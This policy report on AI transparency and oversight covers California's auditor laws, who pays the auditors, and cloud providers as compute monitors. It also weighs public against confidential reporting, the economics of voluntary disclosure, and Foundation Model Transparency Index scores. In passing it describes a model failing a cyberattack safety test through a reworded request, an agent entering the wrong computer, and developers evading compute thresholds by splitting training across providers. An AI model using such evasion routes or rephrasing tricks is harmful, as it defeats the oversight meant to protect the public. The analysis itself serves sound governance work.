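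California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a status called *independent verification organisation* for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for this status and procedures for withdrawing it, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. These organisations must report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit.

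The 2025 version of the bill would have let private bodies certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence against some lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have set up a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has neither the defence nor the commission. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

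The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of whether an AI system's controls meet state law must register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the auditor must give the audited company a signed report that describes any important gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for ten years. Anyone may report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. The law does not require the auditor to send the report to the state.

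AB 1405 also has rules on independence. Auditors may not assess their own work, and may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the company in the previous twelve months and had significant responsibility there for the subject of the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for twelve months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

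### When the audited company pays

In Illinois the developer hires the auditor. Both Californian laws also let the audited company pay, although SB 813 forbids an independent verification organisation from accepting a fee that depends on the result. An auditor could still soften a report for fear of losing the client the following year.

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop accounting fraud, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Other professions consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for six frontier developers, and equally for each, would get about 17% of its fees from each one.

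Even an auditor that nobody can bribe may tell the public very little. Alessandro Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, modelled a seller who knows a product's quality, buyers who do not, and a single certifier that can measure it perfectly. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule, which it always follows. The seller then decides whether to pay for the test.

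Suppose a product is worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. A certifier that discloses the exact value earns most by charging 25. Sellers whose products are worth more than 50 then pay for a certificate. A seller whose product is worth exactly 50 gets 25 either way, because a certified product sells for 50 minus the fee, and uncertified products sell for their average value of 25. Half of the sellers pay, so the certifier's income averages 12.50 per seller in the market.

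The certifier can earn about four times as much by disclosing only that a product has a certificate. If buyers assume that anything uncertified is worthless, every seller needs a certificate. Buyers then pay the average value of 50 for any certified product, and the certifier can take almost all of it as its fee. Because every product is certified, buyers learn nothing from the certificate. If some products would leave buyers worse off, the certifier rejects those and discloses only that the rest have passed.

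Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything. This gives some support to having many AI auditors, but buyers in his model know each certifier's disclosure rule and pay less for a vague certificate. A hospital buying an AI service may not know whether "independently audited" means a few weeks of testing or years of unrestricted access. Standard assurance levels would help. A law that specifies what the report must contain would also help, because the auditor could then no longer publish only a pass. Illinois's requirement to explain each deviation is a step in this direction, although redactions could remove much of the explanation.

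The best evidence on who should pay comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat already required many plants to have yearly environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the rest moved to a new one with these changes:

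- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as *back-checking*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems during the trial reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them.

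Plants in the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those in the old one (a standard deviation measures how far readings typically are from the average), and the plants with the highest emissions made most of the cuts. This matters for AI audits because it suggests that honest reports can lead companies to reduce the harm itself, at least where a regulator will act on them, as Gujarat's could by fining plants or even closing them.

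The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. They would also be harder to copy in AI. Measuring the dust in a chimney takes a short visit and a standard instrument, while repeating even part of an AI audit could take weeks and require the same confidential access as the original auditor had. Random assignment works well with hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, but with a handful of developers it could assign a biosecurity specialist to examine a company's cyber defences, or give a developer an auditor that has just seen its main rival's secrets.

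The difficulties are smaller if auditors are paid from a central fund. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois is already allowed to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, and a legislature could use a similar levy to pay auditors. A public body could choose each auditor from a short list of qualified ones, and the developer could object on stated grounds such as a conflict of interest. Repeat checks of the auditors' work could cover a few important tests each year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay auditors, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. They also propose an oversight body that could repeat audits and withdraw credentials, modelled on the board that the United States created after Enron to supervise the auditors of public companies. They do not recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because there is little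 evidence comparing the alternatives.

### What cloud providers can see

Auditors need the developer's cooperation to see anything confidential, but compute providers already have some information about their customers because they own the machines and bill for their use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for these providers in enforcing AI rules.

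- As *securers*, they protect models, training data and customers' secrets from theft and attack.
- As *record keepers*, they store basic information about who used how much computing power.
- As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and whether particular activities match what the customer reported.
- As *enforcers*, they limit or refuse service to customers that break the rules.

A law could require reporting to the government in addition to any of these tasks. Governments already use other industries in similar ways. Banks verify their customers' identities, keep records and block illegal payments, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

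Anyone who sees the bill for rented chips can roughly estimate how much computation they did. If the company in the example rented 100,000 chips for 87 days, and each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could have done up to 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The real total would be lower, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30% to 50% of their maximum, they would have done between about 2.3 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which fits the company's own figure of 3 × 10²⁶. To stay under California's threshold of 10²⁶, the chips would have had to work at less than about 13% of their capacity, and few companies would pay for so much idle hardware.

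The bill alone can't show that all this work went into one model. The customer might have run hundreds of small experiments, or served an existing model to the public. Hardware records can help. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange a lot of data with one another, while the load from serving a model rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably distinguish training from inference and measure the compute each used, without reading confidential material.

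A cloud provider can't tell what kind of data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless it has access to the customer's code and data. The failed cyberattack test would have used a tiny fraction of the computing power used for training, and nothing in the customer's bill would distinguish it from other work. Providers could therefore help officials find a large undeclared model or catch a false compute figure, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the model was dangerous.

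Providers have a conflict of interest much like the auditors'. A frontier developer may be one of a provider's largest customers, and some providers are also developers' partners, as Microsoft is with OpenAI and Amazon and Google are with Anthropic. A provider that reported its partner's undeclared training run could damage its own business. Penalties for failing to report would give it a reason to report anyway, as they do for banks.

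### Objections to using cloud providers

The most obvious gap is that some frontier developers, such as Google and Meta, train in their own data centres, so there is no outside cloud provider to report on them. Heim and colleagues would count anyone who supplies computing power above a certain scale as a provider, even if the only user was another part of the same company. This prevents a company from escaping the duty by calling its use internal, but the company would then be reporting on itself, without the independence that made cloud providers attractive. An auditor with access to the compute accounts is a better answer for these developers. Officials could also compare the accounts with the company's chip purchases and electricity use, which outside suppliers know.

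A developer could also avoid the thresholds by splitting a run between providers. If the company in the example divided its training equally between four providers, each would see 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American thresholds. Providers could counter this by reporting use well below the threshold to a common recipient, which could add up each customer's total. The recipient would need verified identities, because a company could hide by renting through subsidiaries or intermediaries. Training across distant sites is also slower and technically harder, though not impossible. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the problems that still need research, and warn that developers could move their work to countries with weaker rules unless many governments took part.

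Required checks could threaten customers' privacy. A cloud provider may host hospital records or a competitor's research, and if it had to inspect workloads, it could begin to read such data routinely. Heim and colleagues answer that the duties should apply only to the few customers working at frontier scale, and should rely on information that providers mostly collect already. These limits protect ordinary customers well but are less reassuring to frontier developers, whose compute use is itself a commercial secret. Foreign customers, including governments, might also avoid American providers that had to report on them.

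In the United States, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, which limits the government's power to demand records. Cloud customers would have a fairly weak claim to keep their bills private. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no protected privacy interest in the records their bank keeps about them. The Court made an exception for long-term phone location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), mainly because such data reveal so much about a person's life. A company's total chip-hours reveal far less. The code and data on rented machines are more like the contents of a letter, and officials would probably need a warrant to see them.

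Cloud providers also have rights in their own records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. A federal court in New York relied on similar reasoning in 2019 when it blocked a city law that required Airbnb and its competitors to hand over data on all their hosts every month. But in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a duty on banks to report large cash transactions. A law that covered only very large training runs, asked for a few basic facts and let the provider contest a demand in court would be closer to the bank rule. A law that collected monthly records on every cloud customer would probably be blocked, as New York's was.

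## The case for direct publication, and the case for reporting less

Auditors, cloud providers and state offices would receive information that the public does not see. Some critics want developers to publish it. Others doubt that the reports are worth the cost or the dangers, and want developers to report less to everyone.

### Evidence that anyone can check

Supporters of publication want safety claims to be open to checking, as scientific claims are. Readers of a scientific paper can look at the data and search for mistakes, so they don't need to take its findings on trust. If a developer or its evaluator publishes a conclusion but withholds the evidence, readers can only decide whether to believe the conclusion.

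AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that Meta announced it had tested its Llama 4 models for help with biological threats and cyberattacks, but did not share the results. Amazon did the same after some adversarial testing of its Nova models. The post's main criticism is that the reports companies do publish mostly fail to support their conclusions. Outsiders can make that criticism only of published reports, and without Meta's results they cannot tell whether its tests were excellent or useless.

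An intermediary could have read Meta's results, but supporters of publication doubt that it would have reported them frankly. METR has acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims about companies whose cooperation it needs. A university researcher can read a published report without the company's cooperation, so they don't risk losing access by pointing out an error.

Supporters of direct publication also worry that an intermediary makes a company's secrecy look respectable. When a company withholds test results on its own authority, journalists and customers may ask why. If a well-regarded evaluator has read the results and accepted the redactions, the company can answer that an independent body has already reviewed them. The public then has less reason to keep asking, even though it has learned little more.

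This complaint is fair when the intermediary can publish only a verdict, or only what the company approves, but it is weaker when the intermediary can publicly dispute a redaction. Even with direct publication, the company still decides what goes into the published text. METR judged Anthropic's public risk report too mild, and could do so only because it had also seen the private one.

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is mostly cautious about openness, but it gives another reason to let outsiders see safety work. Bostrom suggests that developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. A model's failure to solve a mathematics problem is obvious, but a weak safeguard can look sound until someone attacks it. Outsiders may therefore improve safety research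 more than the rest of AI research.

### What could be public

A company could publish some items and keep others confidential. Belfield separately weighs items that a company could disclose before a training run, though he reaches no final judgment on several of them.

| Item | Reason to publish | Reason to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks | Outsiders can later check whether the testers got what the company promised | Very little, since companies already name their testers after release |
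| Start and end dates of training | Evaluators can reserve staff and cybersecurity agencies can prepare | Rivals can change their own plans |
| Expected training compute | Outsiders can estimate capability, energy use and emissions | Rivals can estimate costs |
| Location, owner and power source of the computing cluster | Outsiders know which company is responsible and can estimate emissions | Attackers learn where the model is |
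| How the company will watch for unexpected abilities during training | The public gets some reassurance and other companies can copy good practice | Attackers may find weak points |

The testing plan is the easiest item to publish. If a company announced that its evaluators would have six weeks and then gave them one, anyone could see the difference. Belfield also hopes companies would compete to have the best plan. One might commit to an *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help, and others might feel pressure to match it.

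The cluster's location is less secret than it seems. Belfield argues that satellite images often show on-site gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power plant, and that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier training run. The economic argument may be weaker now that companies use much more computation to run their models, but a building of that size is still hard to hide.

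Publication can also avoid problems with competition law. Belfield thinks these problems should not arise when a company publishes information or gives it to a government, but he adds that companies could also reduce the legal risk by sharing through a third party. Competition law is therefore a stronger reason to choose publication over private exchange between rivals than over sharing through a third party.

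Test results need to be divided more finely. The company in the running example could publish that its model failed the cyberattack test, how often it failed, and whether the problem had been fixed. It should withhold the wording of the successful request at first, because that wording may still work on competitors' models after the company has fixed its own. Competitors need a private warning before the public gets the details. Even the bare announcement helps attackers slightly, because they learn that a successful rephrasing exists.

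Publication also has a timing problem. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) states that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A report published with the product comes too late to warn anyone about this period. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* asks developers to be more transparent about non-public models too, but accepts that they need not share everything, because transparency sometimes conflicts with security. Publishing an unreleased model's abilities shows rivals what is coming and helps thieves decide what to steal. A developer can report confidentially during the period of internal use without giving rivals or thieves this information.

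### How openness can make things worse

Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He worries mainly about its effect on competition. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in data and computing power, and the leader's advantage shrinks.

A smaller lead leaves less time for safety. Suppose a developer needs six more months to build and test controls after its system otherwise works. If it has a one-year lead, it can take the six months and still be ahead, but if its lead is only two months, it would have to let a less careful competitor pass. Similarly, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use safeguards that make its system slower or less capable and still stay ahead.

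Having more competitors also raises the risk. If each had an independent 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one would be willing is about 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten. Bostrom does accept that a closer race has one political advantage, because a single small group is less likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI.

He applies the argument to some kinds of disclosure more than others. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but he cites a simple model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which it worsens the race on average, even if it reveals nothing about how to build the systems. For example, a company that learns a rival is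 only weeks behind has more reason to shorten its tests.

Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative, and he wrote before today's language models existed, but his argument against publishing methods is still a good one. It applies to much of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its research speed. It is a weak argument against publishing that a safety test failed or that an agent got into the wrong computer. For information about capabilities, it favours reporting to an intermediary, which can choose who sees the information, over publishing it. In a note, Bostrom suggests a trusted neutral third party to monitor progress at different organisations and help them coordinate at important moments.

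### Whether compute is worth reporting

People who want less reporting often begin by criticizing the use of training compute, because so many duties depend on it. In a 2024 essay, Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere For AI, questioned whether training compute is a good guide to risk and warned that thresholds based on it could soon be out of date. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer built on the essay, adds that thresholds could divert AI safety work from nearer-term harms. It suggests thresholds that change over time, other ways of choosing which models to examine, and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in where thresholds are set.

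Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the thresholds but concede much of the criticism. They describe a chain of imperfect relationships in which more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. These imperfections can compound. For example, if each link were a linear correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk.

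They therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter. They think cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final requirements. A compute threshold can justify making a company notify the government and test its model, but the safeguards the company must adopt should usually depend on the test results instead. European law already uses such a filter for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Having that many users does not show that a platform is harmful, but regulators can use the figure to decide which platforms to examine.

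Heim and Koessler favor filtering models by training compute rather than directly by capability because regulators need a measure that is easy to apply and available before training, and capability tests are neither. A developer can also adjust a model's score on a particular test more easily than it can cut training compute without losing capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls for thresholds that could trigger a pause in development, adds that tests cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose.

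Part of this defence is now out of date. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually needed about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Developers now put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so California's law, which counts that as well as pre-training, now looks like the better rule. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. It would be below a threshold of 10²⁶ under Heim and Koessler's method, but above it under California's law.

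No such adjustment deals with inference, which can also make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that this has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might waste most of the computation if given 100,000 times as much. But counting inference toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total depends on how people use a model. The same model could fall below the threshold when drafting a letter and above it when spending a week looking for flaws in a bank's software. The paper raises the possibility of a second, lower threshold for some systems. Lawmakers have not adopted one, and *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that none of the threshold regimes it compared attached a duty to inference.

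A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Officials could struggle to read that many reports. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports, but Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. The European Commission can at least change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament.

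The critics are right that a compute figure reveals little about danger, and work on inference has strengthened their case since 2024. But that means recipients need test results and incident reports as well. The critics' point is a good argument against a law that requires little besides compute figures, but it does little to support sending less information.

### The cost to smaller developers

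Much of the cost of reporting does not depend on the company's size. Suppose that preparing reports costs $500,000 a year in staff and legal fees. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computation for a final training run cost about $70 million at 10²⁶ operations and about $7 million at 10²⁵. Reporting would add less than 1% to the cost of the larger run and about 7% to the cost of the smaller one.

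A compute threshold protects small developers only while large runs remain expensive. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $9 million after a little over six years, and the threshold would cover much smaller companies.

The burden of reporting depends heavily on what the law requires. Belfield argues that information about a planned training run takes little effort to share because the company already has it. He is probably right about dates, compute and testing plans, but an annual audit creates new work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that rules restricting how a company may deploy a model need careful cost-benefit analysis, while a duty to register a large model has little downside and lets the government see who is developing what.

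Publishing a report may burden a small company more than filing one confidentially. The company's lawyers would have to check the whole text for trade secrets, and a start-up whose main asset is an unusual training method has more to lose from one careless sentence than Google does. A legislature could limit the burden by requiring only a short confidential notice from small companies and reserving audits for large ones.

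### The fear of state surveillance

Even a well-designed reporting system could give a government information that it later misuses. A report on a jailbreak might include the user's name and conversation, and an office that collected such reports would gradually build files on people who had broken no law. Sastry and colleagues see compute as a useful tool of government, but they count centralised control among its dangers and propose guardrails to limit its effects on individuals.

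Reports about models rarely need to identify users. The first incident reports due in California and New York, for instance, don't have to name anyone. If someone uses a model to commit a crime, the police can seek that person's records through the usual legal process.

Compute thresholds limit how many customers are monitored, as well as the cost of monitoring them. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discusses proposals that would make data centres verify their customers' identities. One of these, in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, covered only customers using enough computation to train a regulated model. The post explains that such limits exist because checking everyone would be "massively burdensome". If developers learned to train frontier models across many small sites, governments would have to choose between checking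 far more customers and missing some training runs. This is a serious problem for reports from cloud providers, but it matters less for developers' reports about themselves.

Governments could also use reports to control the developers. Bostrom expects that openness about capabilities would make nationalisation more likely, because officials could see when and where to step in. He doesn't assume that nationalisation would be bad, since that depends largely on who would otherwise control advanced AI. People who fear nationalisation have little to gain from publication, because the government can read the reports too. They have more reason to prefer a private recipient that releases only totals, although a court might still order that recipient to hand over the details.

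### Which objections defeat an intermediary

Developers can publish testing plans, general safety policies and plain statements of whether a model passed a test, so these do not need to go through an intermediary. The case for publication does not extend to working attack methods, security details, research techniques or most facts about unreleased models. If a developer does not report these confidentially, usually nobody outside the company finds out.

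The objection about dependence is more serious, because the public cannot rely on a single evaluator if the company chooses whether to admit it and can restrict its evidence at will. Giving an evaluator a legal right of access, or having several evaluators check one another's work, could resolve most of this problem.

The doubts about compute are a reason for recipients not to rely too heavily on one number, and the cost to small developers is a reason not to require a full report from every developer. Fear of surveillance is a reason to leave out users' identities and, for some people, to prefer a private recipient to a public office. None of these objections rules out an intermediary that receives a narrow set of sensitive facts, as long as it can keep them secret.

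## Whether developers report enough without a legal duty

Even an intermediary that keeps secrets well is of little use if the developers with the worst news don't report to it. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a simpler version of this problem: when sellers will tell buyers what they know about a product if no law requires it. They first concluded that sellers nearly always will, but that conclusion depends on conditions that AI developers mostly do not meet.

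### Why silence can be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that sellers may disclose even bad results, because buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding something worse. Suppose there are many AI developers, and each knows its own model's safety score, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. A developer can prove its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Customers pay more for safer models, and they assume that a silent developer's model has the average score of the silent group.

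If all the developers stayed silent, customers would value each at 50, so every developer with a score above 50 would gain by proving it. The rest would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would gain by disclosing too. The average among those still silent would fall to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain. Economists call this *unravelling*, and in a market where it happened, a reporting law would be unnecessary.

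The assumption that companies cannot lie is more realistic than it sounds, because a false claim carries a legal risk that silence often does not. CNA explains that the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company suspected of misrepresenting its safety by concealing known weaknesses.

The assumption that disclosure is free is less realistic. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure. Suppose it is 10, in the same units as the scores, and let t be the score at which a developer does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. If it discloses, it ends up with t − 10. If it stays silent, it joins a group with scores from 0 to t, and customers value it at t/2. Setting t − 10 = t/2 gives t = 20, so developers below 20 stay silent and customers value them at 10. The threshold in this example is twice the cost, so a cost of 30 would silence every developer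 below 60, and a cost of 50 would silence everyone.

The main drawback of disclosure for an AI developer is probably what rivals learn from it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, point out that the size of this drawback depends on things outsiders cannot see, such as how easily competitors could copy the technology. Disclosure may even help the developer if it convinces competitors that they cannot catch up. This makes silence harder to interpret, because a developer that does not report may have a poor score, or a good score that it cannot prove without revealing a valuable secret.

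Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts and found many forecasts of bad news, which older models with a single fixed cost rule out. So companies sometimes volunteer bad news. But investors can later compare a forecast with actual earnings, while outsiders have no comparable check on a safety report.

### When outsiders do not know what the developer knows

Ronald Dye argued in 1985 that companies can also stay silent because outsiders may not know whether they have the information. A developer that never tested whether its model can help with cyberattacks has nothing to report, and a developer whose model failed that test can pretend it never ran one.

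Suppose half of the developers have tested their models and disclosure is free. Tested developers with scores below about 41 now stay silent. Out of 100 developers, 50 have no results, and their models would average 50 if tested. About 21 others hide their results, which average about 21. The average for all 71 silent developers is about 41, so a developer with exactly that score gains nothing by disclosing it. Customers can't tell which silent developers have results, so they can't mark down the 21 without also marking down the 50. If disclosure also costs 10, the threshold rises to about 52, and just over half of the developers with results withhold them.

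This fits AI better than the original theory does, because outsiders often do not know which tests a developer has run. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reports, in a review of earlier work, that unravelling fails when outsiders are unsure how much evidence a sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has no more. Even a developer that publishes ten tests cannot easily prove that it ran no others.

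A legal duty changes these calculations by adding a fine for silence. If disclosure costs 10 and a silent developer expects to pay 10 in fines, the two cancel out and every developer discloses, provided customers know that all of them have results. If half of the developers have no results, an expected fine of 10 for hiding a result lowers the disclosure threshold only from 41 to about 32, even if disclosure is free. The expected fine would have to reach 50 before the developer with the worst result reported it. If the authorities caught one in ten developers who hid results, the actual fine would have to be 500, five times what customers would pay for a perfectly safe model.

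Requiring the test as well as the report may therefore be more effective. If every developer has to run a cyberattack test, none can plausibly claim to have no result, and one that reports nothing will again be suspected of hiding a bad result. European law partly does this by requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess particular threats, including cyberattacks.

### When the report is confidential

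If the intermediary keeps everything confidential except which developers took part, customers cannot reward a good report, because a developer with a score of 90 looks the same to them as one with a score of 15. The developers that start the unravelling in the original theory therefore have little reason to report first.

Whether developers take part may depend mostly on what everyone expects. Suppose taking part costs 10 and the intermediary passes nothing on. If every developer takes part and customers assume the worst of any that refuses, each participant is worth 50 to customers and keeps 40, while a developer that refused would get nothing. But if nobody takes part and customers draw no conclusion from that, each developer is already worth 50, so joining makes sense only if customers would then assume a score above 60. Either situation could last for years. This favours having many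 companies commit at once, as Kolt and colleagues propose.

Even when customers press developers to join a reporting scheme, they put little pressure on them to report fully. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies an audience that has only a few possible responses. Such an audience cannot react to small changes in what it believes, so senders can withhold some information. A bank that asks only whether its AI supplier belongs to a reporting scheme is this kind of audience.

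The developer may also keep a right to stop the intermediary from reporting. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives the example of a sender who hires a trusted certifier but can stop it from reporting anything once the result is in. Being able to leave METR's pilot silently gave companies much the same option. As in the situation Dye describes, outsiders who hear nothing then do not know whether there was a report to suppress.

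Confidentiality reduces the other main obstacle, the fear of informing rivals. A developer might give an intermediary a compute figure that it would never publish. The theory does not show whether this benefit outweighs losing any reward from customers for public disclosure. This probably varies by item, and confidentiality should help most with facts that are useful to rivals but of little interest to customers.

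Developers can also benefit from one another's reports without contributing. Suppose six companies each have a finding to report. A company that reports its finding loses 10, and each of the other five gains 4. If all six report, each gains 20 and loses 10. A company that stays quiet while the others report gains 20 and loses nothing, so each is tempted to stay quiet, although all would be worse off if they all did. Kolt and colleagues would exclude companies that contribute nothing. That deals with the crudest free-riding, but not with a company that reports only minor weaknesses.

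### Leaders and laggards

Whether a company leads in capability, safety or both affects what it wants to disclose. A company whose models do well in safety tests gains customers and goodwill by publishing the results. A company with the most capable models has the most to lose by revealing how it built them. A company that leads in both would probably publish its safety policies and test scores but withhold details of its compute, data and research methods.

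A company that is behind in capability has fewer secrets worth copying and may learn a lot from other developers' reports, so it has good reason to join an information exchange. If it is also behind in safety, it has little to gain from publishing its results and may avoid testing. Companies with better safety results already have some reason to report them, so a legal duty would probably affect safety reporting most at companies with weak results. It would affect compute reporting most at the companies that lead in capability.

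### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed record of what developers disclose to the public. Researchers at several American universities have published three editions, each of which scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the compute used in the final training run. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was meant to show whether the industry was becoming more open over time, but average scores are hard to compare because the method changed with each edition.

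| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Public documents gathered by the researchers | Reports submitted by the companies | Reports from seven companies; the researchers gathered material on the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | New set of 100 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

For the second edition of the index, researchers asked 19 developers for reports and 14 supplied them (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). In these reports, companies published information for the first time on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Much of the rise in scores in 2024 therefore came from asking. This is fairly good evidence for the voluntary approach, since academics with no legal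 power got companies to publish new information. But the average score of 58 leaves out the five developers that supplied no report, so it overstates the industry's openness if they were more secretive than the rest.

The fall in 2025 is also partly due to method. The new indicators covered different things, and two of the companies added that year, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14 each. Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic lost 5, but neither submitted a report in 2025, so part of each drop may reflect information that the researchers could not find. These explanations do not fully account for the drops among companies that did submit reports, including Meta (29 points), OpenAI (14), Google (6) and Amazon (2).

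Some of those losses may come from the new indicators, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. A regulator that had relied on Meta's openness in 2023 would have had no legal right to the same information two years later.

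The scores fit the theory in some respects. The three most open companies in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask for documents that consumers would not read. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. This would make sense if customers and journalists notice only the worst performers.

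Companies were fairly willing to publish safety test results, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Much of what companies volunteer about safety is therefore hard to rely on.

The Index scores only what the public can see, which is a more basic limit when the question is confidential reporting. A company that told a regulator everything and published nothing would score very badly. Anthropic received a middling score in 2025, yet the following year it gave METR far more information than it made public.

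### The decline in published compute

Training compute is among the things companies disclose least. In their reports for the 2024 Index, several companies disclosed for the first time how many operations they had used. But Chan and colleagues say that many frontier companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute that year. Both can be true because the Index also covers smaller developers.

Wan and colleagues document one clear withdrawal of information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed a compute figure of 6 × 10²³ operations, with estimates of energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, though it was still one of the three most open companies overall. Even an open company may therefore stop publishing its compute, but this case is weak evidence about the frontier, because the 2024 figure was less than a hundredth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. The evidence for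 a decline at the frontier is mainly Chan and colleagues' statement, which doesn't include a count of models with and without a published figure.

The decline is easy to explain, though. A hospital choosing an AI service has no reason to prefer a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to one that took 1 × 10²⁶, so it won't think worse of a developer that gives no figure. The developer also knows that rivals can use the figure. Since disclosure brings almost no reward and a definite disadvantage, the theory predicts that nearly all developers will stay silent, including those with excellent safety records.

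Waiting for developers to voluntarily publish how they divide their compute looks unpromising. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations use public sources to estimate the split, but such estimates can't replace the companies' own accounts. Confidential voluntary reporting may work better, as it did when Anthropic gave METR its compute data. A duty to report total compute to a regulator would put all developers in the same position and impose little burden.

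### Promises to the White House

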